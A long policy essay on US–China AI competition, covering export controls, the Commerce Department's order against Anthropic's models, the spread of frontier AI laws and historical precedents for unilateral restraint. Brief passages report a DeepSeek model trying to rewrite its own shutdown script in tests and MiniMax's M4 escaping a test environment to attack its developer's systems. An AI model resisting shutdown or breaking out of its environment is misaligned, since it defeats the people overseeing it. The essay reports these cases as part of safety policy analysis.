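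A long national halt uses up much more of a country's lead. If the United States had a six-month lead and stopped for six months while everyone else continued at full speed, it would lose all of it. If followers went only half as fast because they had nothing new to copy, it would keep three months. Shulman would therefore rather the country save its lead for when systems are more dangerous.

### Chips and stolen weights

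Some domestic rules protect or extend the lead. The most important are export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. These projections can be converted into time in the same way as before.

| Policy | American additions compared with China's | What that ratio is worth |
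|---|---|---|
| Export controls and no smuggling | 31 times | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Export controls with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times | 1 to 2 years |
| Direct sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 times | 4 to 7 months |

The ratios describe one year's new chips, so the full effect on the lead would take several years to appear. The last column also relies on Alexander's generous conversion. Still, allowing direct sales would reduce the lead about eighty times as much as a 2% compliance burden would, and that comparison doesn't depend on the conversion. Astral Codex Ten complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, also wanted to sell China more chips. Someone mainly worried about losing the lead should care far more about smuggling than about SB 53. The federal bureau that polices smuggling had only about $50 million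 a year for chip enforcement when Alexander wrote.

Theft of a model's weights could reduce the lead even more. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, and Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity law. If complying uses up 0.9% of the lead and theft would eliminate all of it, making theft one percentage point less likely would more than offset the loss from complying. The law might not reduce the risk that much, since it requires companies to describe their security without setting a standard for it. A law that set a standard would use up more of the lead but might protect it better.

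### The order against Fable and Mythos

A government can also restrict who may use a model, though such restrictions can be clumsy. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered that any foreign national, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States, would need a licence to access the company's Fable and Mythos models. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone.

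Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on rules meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But it had never treated a model as a controlled technology, and it had concluded in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it that power, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

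The order didn't last long. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

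The government issued the order because researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, so its main purpose was to prevent misuse. The order might also have made distillation harder for a few weeks. But a longer ban of this kind could shrink the lead by keeping foreign researchers at American companies away from the models they were building. Blocking suspicious accounts would interfere less with a company's own research.

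### Self-sufficiency and distrust

All these measures may lead other countries to build what they can no longer buy. The reaction to the June order was immediate, even among American allies. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes "panic and anxiety" among politicians around the world about their dependence on American AI. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) proposed ways to increase European autonomy. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concluded that the order had given Brussels a new incentive to seek technological sovereignty.

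Europe can't build a frontier developer in a few weeks, and the European projects were mostly statements of intent. But if they succeed over several years, they would reduce the share of frontier AI that American law covers. The United States also needs allies to make its chip export controls work. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and smugglers have moved many chips through Singapore and Malaysia.

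China has more reason to become self-sufficient and has been trying for longer. Critics say export controls speed this up, or that scarcity teaches Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Alexander answers that China would try to make its own chips anyway, since it doesn't want to depend on any foreign power, and that its models are no more efficient with computing power than American ones. He also asks why people who think scarcity helps China never recommend it for the United States.

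Alexander's answer is most convincing if advanced AI arrives soon. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and he expects China to need until the 2030s to solve its chip shortage. If dangerous systems are two years away, export controls will have had most of their effect before Chinese factories catch up. But if those systems are fifteen years away, the United States may have pushed China to build a competing chip industry when it could have kept China buying American chips.

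The race model also accounts for distrust. The leader's safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, so a measure that doubles both makes nobody safer. If enmity rises proportionally less than the lead, the leader can be more cautious. Nobody knows how much chip controls have increased Chinese enmity, but a government that believes a rival is trying to hold it back permanently has less reason to let that rival win.

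This danger is greatest when a state threatens to disable a rival's project, which it could do by bombing a data centre or sabotaging it with a cyberattack. Belrose quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and warned that countries that had paused would be tempted to start wars with those that had not. Yudkowsky was writing about enforcing an international moratorium. A country that made the same threat alone, to stay ahead, would find it much harder to persuade its rival that it was acting for everyone's safety. The threat might delay a dangerous project by years, but it might also start a war.

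### Whether speed buys a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up regulation makes strategic sense only if three things are true: extra speed produces a durable lead, regulation substantially slows innovation, and racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. He thinks all three are false.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a country shouldn't give up permanent safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. Percentage gaps like these are poor evidence, but more careful tests partly support him, because they show that other developers usually match a new American model within months.

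But American companies have stayed ahead since 2023 by continually building better models, even though each model loses its advantage within a year. Abiri's argument counts against the hope of winning first and writing the rules afterwards, because a rival would still be only a few months behind. It doesn't answer Shulman, who wants a few months of slack at the most dangerous moment. Shulman's case for not wasting a lead is even stronger if leads are always short.

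Abiri has better support for the second condition. He says that companies have found well-designed rules helpful and that clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, which may not closely resemble AI regulation, but one review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. Alexander also estimates a small effect, with the repeal of a transparency law gaining the United States three to six days. If that is right, it hardly matters how durable the lead is.

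Whether the third condition holds depends on which rules a country gives up. Removing duties to protect model weights could shorten the lead that deregulation was meant to extend. Dropping a required six-month wait before training would lengthen the lead, but the government would have to decide whether the extra time was worth the extra danger at home.

China has faced a similar choice. Its regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the generative AI rules they issued in 2023, and Abiri cites scholars who think competition with the United States was part of the reason. The regulators kept the security assessments and the controls on political content, and Chinese companies have still come within months of the most advanced American models.

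## Whether other countries copy domestic AI rules

A domestic rule could make foreign projects safer if foreign companies or governments adopted it. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law* that American state legislators hoped to shape AI governance for everyone, not only their own citizens. California's law has spread quickly within the United States, and its influence there is easy to trace. Some Chinese developers seem to have borrowed ideas from abroad, but there is no clear case of a foreign AI law changing what a Chinese company releases or a Chinese regulator requires.

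### How a rule crosses a border

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In the de facto version, a company changes its product to satisfy European law and then sells the same product everywhere, because making a second version would cost more. In the de jure version, another government writes a similar rule into its own law. The de facto version can lead to the de jure one, since companies that already comply for European customers lose little if their own government adopts the same rule.

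In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of the EU's planned AI Act would spread both de facto and de jure. Building on Bradford's work, they listed five conditions that make de facto spread more likely, some of which frontier AI meets better than others.

For foreign developers to follow a market's rules, the market must be too valuable to abandon. Europe clearly is valuable to American developers, and increasingly to Chinese ones. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that European companies are moving work to Chinese models, partly because the US order against Fable in June showed how suddenly they could lose access to American ones. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to a DeepSeek model. But a European company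 that downloads a model's weights may pay the developer nothing, so the developer has less to lose by ignoring European law than a carmaker that sells there.

The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have nothing new to adopt. The EU's frontier rules are stricter, since they cover more harms than the American state laws and China has no binding equivalent.

Enforcing AI rules takes staff and expertise. In July 2026 the European Commission presented a new team to police AI companies around the world, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). By October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

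Demand should be fairly inelastic, meaning customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful. European businesses probably won't give up AI, but they do switch suppliers to save money, so a developer that complied at great expense could lose customers to one that didn't.

Finally, it must be expensive to make separate versions for different markets. This is true of only some frontier AI rules. A company that has tested a model for dangerous capabilities to comply with EU rules has the results for every other market too, and one that secures its weights against theft secures them everywhere. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can easily switch labels and filters on or off by country. The de facto effect is therefore most plausible for testing and security.

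American companies have behaved roughly as Siegmann and Anderljung expected. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI also explained how its safety work matched the EU's Code of Practice. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Anthropic has published such a policy since 2023. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, had no published framework and came last of the nine companies in the index. The reviewers only considered evidence up to 3 June, two months before the Commission could impose fines, so Mistral may have improved since.

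Siegmann and Anderljung also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the text of the EU's law, because China had already adopted many laws inspired by European ones. So far, the clearest copying of frontier AI rules has been between American states.

### From California to New York and Illinois

In July 2025, the main state bills still differed considerably. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a New York bill that applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing more than 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. A Michigan bill required an annual outside audit, while California's SB 53 included neither an audit requirement nor a ban on releasing such models.

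California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. They replaced New York's spending test with California's compute and revenue thresholds and dropped the ban on risky releases. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's move toward California's rules a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". Unlike California's law, New York's does not protect employees who report dangers or violations at their companies.

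Illinois used the same thresholds in July but added the annual audit that California had left out. A Massachusetts bill also follows California closely, according to CSIS, but it had not passed when the think tank finished its analysis in June. Michigan's bill, which was still at an early stage, would cover companies that had spent more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors wanted to reach cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1.

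The details are better evidence of copying than the general resemblance. Two legislatures could easily decide independently that developers should write safety plans, but they are much less likely to independently define a large developer by $500 million in revenue and a catastrophe by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York's earlier text had set the second threshold at 100, and the state changed it after California settled on 50.

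The House draft of a federal law also borrows from state laws. Besides the safety plans and the revenue test, it includes a system of independent verification organisations that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted.

### The same experts in Sacramento and Brussels

The EU's Code of Practice has a lot in common with the American laws, including safety plans and assessments of dangerous capabilities. But CSIS doubts that Europe exported this approach. It argues that the frameworks evolved together between 2023 and 2025, because many of the same people and companies worked on all of them.

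Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and many civil society groups, some of which shared funders, commented on both the European and American proposals. American legislators took their 10^26 threshold from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its own rules for frontier models. The timing of the later texts doesn't show that one caused the other either, because the EU published its Code in July 2025, the same month that State Senator Scott Wiener proposed adding most of the transparency duties to SB 53.

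If the same experts recommended safety plans to California and the EU, the two laws would look alike even if neither legislature had read the other's text. In that case, a third law elsewhere might not lead anyone to copy it. Company practices could also explain the resemblance, since several companies had published safety plans before any law required them to. CSIS doesn't rule out European influence, and it thinks SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on New York and Massachusetts. So there is strong evidence that California influenced New York, but only weak evidence that Brussels influenced California.

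Laws in East Asia are also hard to trace to one source. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes special duties for "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does for high-risk ones. It also makes developers manage the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order. California's SB 53 can't have been the model, because it became law nine months after South Korea's legislature passed the act. Japan's 2025 law instead promotes AI and imposes no fines on companies.

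Rules may spread most easily between countries whose experts already talk to each other, and a few of those conversations involve Chinese groups. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, held a workshop with Bommasani and others on managing the risks of open-weight models, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies rarely publish safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had a result at or before launch. The sample includes five years of releases, so it may understate what companies do with their latest flagships.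 Companies may also test in private. According to Digitimes, DeepSeek reportedly did so, though the scope and timing of its tests are unknown. Digitimes cites experts who think Beijing's vigilance about AI makes companies discreet. American developers, by contrast, publish risk assessments partly to help raise money.

Chinese companies have been more willing to sign promises. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments that closely resembled those from an international summit in Seoul, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was inconsistent elsewhere too. In June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had not published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

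DeepSeek changed this on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of a policy for managing "systemic risk". Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how it works. For each of several dangers, DeepSeek compares a new model with those already available:

- If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish its weights after ordinary safety tests.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones, it needs further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
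- If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show that the remaining risk is well below its red lines.

DeepSeek tests the models without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights wouldn't have those filters.

DeepSeek's policy appears to draw partly on EU rules. It uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four areas of concern are all on the Commission's list: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Commission also lists radiological and nuclear incidents and threats to fundamental rights. The American state laws are less likely to have been the model because they don't cover manipulation. DeepSeek also published the policy four months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

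DeepSeek's policy could have explanations other than EU law. The policy refers to red lines in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The framework's first version drew on international practice, so foreign ideas may have reached DeepSeek through Chinese researchers. Bad publicity in China could also have mattered more than EU law. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% of tests with them.

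The policy is a real change on paper, whatever prompted it. One weakness is that its tiers depend on what other companies release. If a careless rival published the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could move its own model into the lowest tier. This is reasonable if attackers already have the rival's model, but it lets the least careful company set the standard. Liu also notes that it is unclear whether companies will keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

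Other Chinese developers have begun to hold back capabilities. MiniMax left some out of the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The company had found that M4 could escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Moonshot limited Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. These steps resemble Anthropic's limited release of Mythos more than anything in SB 53, which doesn't require a company to withhold a model. The Chinese developers may have been copying American companies, or they may have discovered the same dangers in their own models.

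European law could influence Chinese AI developers more as their European sales grow, but Chinese law may limit that influence. By August, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but no major Chinese model developer had. Huxiu's explanation is that Chinese companies that commit themselves to the European market might run into China's own restrictions on sending advanced model weights abroad. The code has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the same explanation could apply to other European rules.

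### What Chinese regulators do

The Chinese government began issuing its own guidance on AI safety before California or New York had a frontier law. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its progress might escape human prediction and control. Many American researchers have a similar worry, but SB 53 is unlikely to be the source of China's concern, because researchers in both countries have discussed it for years.

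China has also expanded its testing. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. ChinAI reports that in July 2025 the academy tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine of them medium risk. Such tests could help Chinese officials, but the academy usually publishes results without naming the models, so foreign governments get little idea of which ones are dangerous.

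Some Chinese and foreign researchers have tried to bring foreign ideas into Chinese AI policy. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that Western-style safety policies, with tests before release and safeguards planned in advance, would fit China's existing system for preventing and responding to emergencies. Two legal scholars at Tongji University studied how the United States and the EU regulate open-source AI, then proposed a Chinese centre to assess the risks of open models. Two other groups of scholars want a national AI law to address extreme risks, including loss of control. If China passed such a law, these proposals might show real foreign influence. As of December 2026 it has not, and its binding rules still focus on content.

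### Copying the weaker version

Even if other countries copy domestic AI rules, they may copy only the mildest ones. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York dropped its ban on risky releases. CSIS describes the remaining measures as the "minimum common denominator" that companies, legislators and other interested groups could accept.

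Copying explains only part of this. New York's bill had already lost its requirement for outside evaluation when the legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Industry opposition better explains that change. But once California had a milder law, companies could ask other states to pass the same one and argue that they shouldn't have to follow different rules in every state.

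Copying can also strengthen a law. New York added loss of control to the risks its law covers and lowered its threshold for deaths, both after California did, and Illinois kept the audit. But the measures that could have stopped a dangerous release disappeared. If China copied SB 53 word for word, a large Chinese developer could publish a safety plan and then publish a dangerous model's weights. DeepSeek's policy is stricter because it rules out a release if the risk is unacceptable, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

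Weaker rules might spread in the same way. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The Commission began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models in August as planned, so the delay is weak evidence of a retreat on catastrophic risk. The companies' weakened pledges to pause are a better example, because some of those pledges now depend on what competitors do. If the EU also weakened its rules for the most advanced models, it would weaken the foreign law most likely to apply to developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

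## Whether restricting oneself first helps to bring about an agreement

Even if no other government copies a domestic rule, the rule might make an international agreement easier to reach. A country that has already restricted its own companies can ask others to do the same. But it may have given away a concession it could have traded for restrictions by other countries.

Unilateral restraint preceded a treaty in three of the four historical cases below, but one of those treaties failed to restrain the main rival and another has never entered into force. The United States and China began talking about AI incidents in 2026, but there is no good evidence that domestic AI rules led them to do so.

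### How going first could help or hurt

A government that limits its own companies may convince a rival that it wants mutual limits, but only if an insincere government would be unlikely to do the same. Suppose Beijing thinks the probability that Washington sincerely wants an agreement is p. A sincere government would adopt a given limit with probability a, and an insincere one with probability b. If Washington adopts that limit, Beijing should put the probability that Washington is sincere at pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

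Suppose Beijing initially puts p, the probability that the American government is sincere, at 50%. A law on reporting incidents is popular and imposes little burden, so perhaps 90% of sincere governments would pass one, but so would 60% of insincere ones. Passing it would raise Beijing's estimate only to 60%. If half of sincere governments and 5% of insincere ones would adopt a halt in training, adopting one would raise the estimate to 91%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an awkward trade-off. Transparency and reporting rules are a weak signal because they shorten the American lead by only days, while a halt would be a strong signal because it could eliminate the lead.

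Another reason today's American laws are a weak signal is that California, New York and Illinois passed them, while the federal government, which would negotiate any agreement, has tried to restrain the states. A Chinese official who studied California's SB 53 would learn more about the state's intentions than about the federal government's.

A country that restricts itself first can also develop working definitions of a dangerous model and a serious incident, and train inspectors who gain experience testing models and investigating incidents. An international agreement needs both, and the country can offer them to others.

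Domestic rules can also change what companies want. A company that bears a cost its foreign competitors avoid has a reason to lobby for an international agreement that binds them too. But it could also lobby to repeal the domestic rule, which is usually easier.

The main argument against going first is that a country gives up something it could have traded for concessions. If the United States had already capped its training runs, China could benefit without capping its own. This worry hardly applies to SB 53, since China gains little from a Californian safety plan and would concede little to get one. It applies much more to chip export controls, though these may give the United States less leverage in a negotiation than they once did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own,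 according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A domestic rule may also reduce the public pressure that an agreement depends on. Voters who hear that their government has dealt with AI safety may stop asking about it. But if the rule brought alarming incidents to light, it could increase that pressure.

### Four precedents

| Who went first | What it gave up | What its main rival did | Agreement |
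|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | Most aerosol sprays containing CFCs | The European Community capped production capacity and cut aerosol use by 30% | Montreal Protocol, 1987; in force since 1989 |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its own program | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972; in force since 1975 |
| Soviet Union, 1985–1987 | Nuclear tests, for almost 19 months | The United States kept testing | None at the time |
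| United States, 1992 | Nuclear tests | Russia had already paused; China tested until July 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996; not in force |

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. As with frontier AI, an American state acted before the federal government. Oregon passed the first ban on CFC aerosols in 1975, and federal agencies banned nearly all of them nationwide in March 1978. The sacrifice was modest because cheap alternatives existed and many consumers had already stopped buying the sprays.

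The European Community, whose producers depended more on aerosols, responded in 1980 with weaker measures. Its cap on production capacity was well above actual output, so its factories could keep increasing production. When negotiators tried to agree on limits in 1985, the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on most CFC aerosols, and the Community proposed a cap on capacity. Each side was asking the other to adopt what it had already done at home. The domestic rules had given negotiators ready-made proposals, but also positions to defend.

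Two things helped to end the stalemate. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. American producers also faced a second round of rules that might bind only them, because an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs further. In September 1986 the producers' trade coalition endorsed an international limit, as did DuPont, the world's largest producer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later.

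This is the best historical evidence that domestic regulation can lead companies to support a treaty. But the threat of new American rules did more to win their support than the aerosol ban, which was by then eight years old. The ban may have delayed a treaty by easing the pressure for one. Public interest faded after 1978, DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and world production of CFCs rose back towards its earlier peak as other uses grew.

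AI resembles CFCs in that a few large companies dominate production and the harm crosses borders. But ozone loss depends on the total amount of CFCs released, so any American reduction helped, whereas one reckless AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe. DuPont could also expect to sell substitutes to a world that had banned CFCs, while an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. Finally, a government might fear that restricting AI would make it lose a war, which was not a concern with giving up CFC sprays.

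### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile. His advisers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Soviet Union had insisted that a treaty on biological weapons also cover chemical weapons. It dropped that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon's decision made the treaty much easier for the United States to accept, because the country had already given up everything the treaty prohibited. It also gave American negotiators less reason to insist on inspections, since they had little of their own left to protect, and the convention doesn't provide for any.

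Around 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the secret programme only in 1992.

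Soviet leaders saw a chance to gain an advantage, but they also distrusted the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact destroyed its stockpile, but its renunciation did not persuade them because they had no trusted way to verify it.

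The case is a warning for AI, which is also a civilian technology with military uses. A government could hide a dangerous AI project inside an ordinary technology company, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons research inside a drug company. One difference is that the largest training runs need big data centres, which are harder to conceal than a few fermenters. The more important difference is that Nixon gave up a weapon his military hardly wanted, and no American or Chinese leader regards frontier AI that way.

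### The Soviet test moratorium

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times, although the United States carried out more than twenty tests while it lasted. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

President Ronald Reagan's administration gave several reasons for refusing. The Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause. The United States was developing new warheads and wanted to test them. And the administration doubted that it could detect every small Soviet explosion.

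The moratorium did weaken the last objection. In July 1986 American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Such access had been almost unthinkable a few years earlier. In August the US House of Representatives voted to suspend all but the smallest American tests for a year, though it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. The moratorium helped show that a future agreement could work, though it didn't stop any American tests.

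If Chinese laboratories paused now, American officials could dismiss the pause, as Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. They could say that the Chinese laboratories were behind and had little to lose, or were waiting for better chips. If American laboratories paused, Chinese officials might suspect them of having stronger models they hadn't released. Seismographs abroad could confirm that the large Soviet explosions had stopped, but a foreign government has no comparable way to tell that a company has stopped training a model.

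### The American moratorium and the test ban treaty

On 2 October 1992, President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending law in which Congress had included a nine-month halt to nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had already declared a new moratorium in 1991, which Russia continued, and France had paused its tests in April 1992, so the United States was not really going first. President Bill Clinton extended the American halt in 1993, and formal negotiations on a worldwide ban began in January 1994.

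France and China continued nuclear testing while states were negotiating the test ban treaty. France resumed testing in September 1995 and carried out six more explosions before stopping for good amid international protests. China, which had conducted far fewer tests than the United States and wanted to finish modernising its warheads, continued until 29 July 1996. Both signed the treaty in September 1996.

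The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. China has signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Although the treaty has not entered into force, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain went decades without a nuclear test explosion, and the treaty's organisation built a worldwide monitoring network.

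The 1992 law also suggests how a country can restrict itself first and keep a bargaining chip. It prohibited American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. An American cap on training could similarly lapse if China trained a model above it, but it would be difficult to know when China had done so.

The United States could stop testing nuclear weapons fairly easily because it had data from more than a thousand explosions and could pay for computer simulations to maintain its arsenal. A halt that other countries joined also tended to preserve its advantage. A unilateral halt in AI would erode the leader's advantage, since followers could use the time to catch up.

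In all four cases, a government gave up something it could have done. SB 53 and the other disclosure laws don't require anyone to stop doing anything, so the cases are better evidence about a cap or a halt than about the rules now in force. The definitions and expertise those rules create could still be useful, as the seismometers in Kazakhstan were.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

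US and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Each side described its approach to managing AI risks, according to the Chinese account on gov.cn and the American one reported by SecurityWeek. The talks produced no results, partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

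Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to revive the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

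| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text doesn't limit the dialogue to systems smarter than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

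Neither text limits what anyone may build or provides for checking compliance, so the arrangement doesn't amount to international limits. The American side has wanted to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

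According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

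The dialogue probably did not meet in November. Neither government had announced a date for it by 17 November, and by early December neither appears to have announced that it had taken place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but that was a meeting of presidents about the whole relationship. Officials might still have held a session of the dialogue without publicising it.

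### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible in principle, since Xi asked for coordination between two countries and Trump rejected global regulation, but they leave little room for a binding agreement.

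The most specific news came the next day from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement loosely, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

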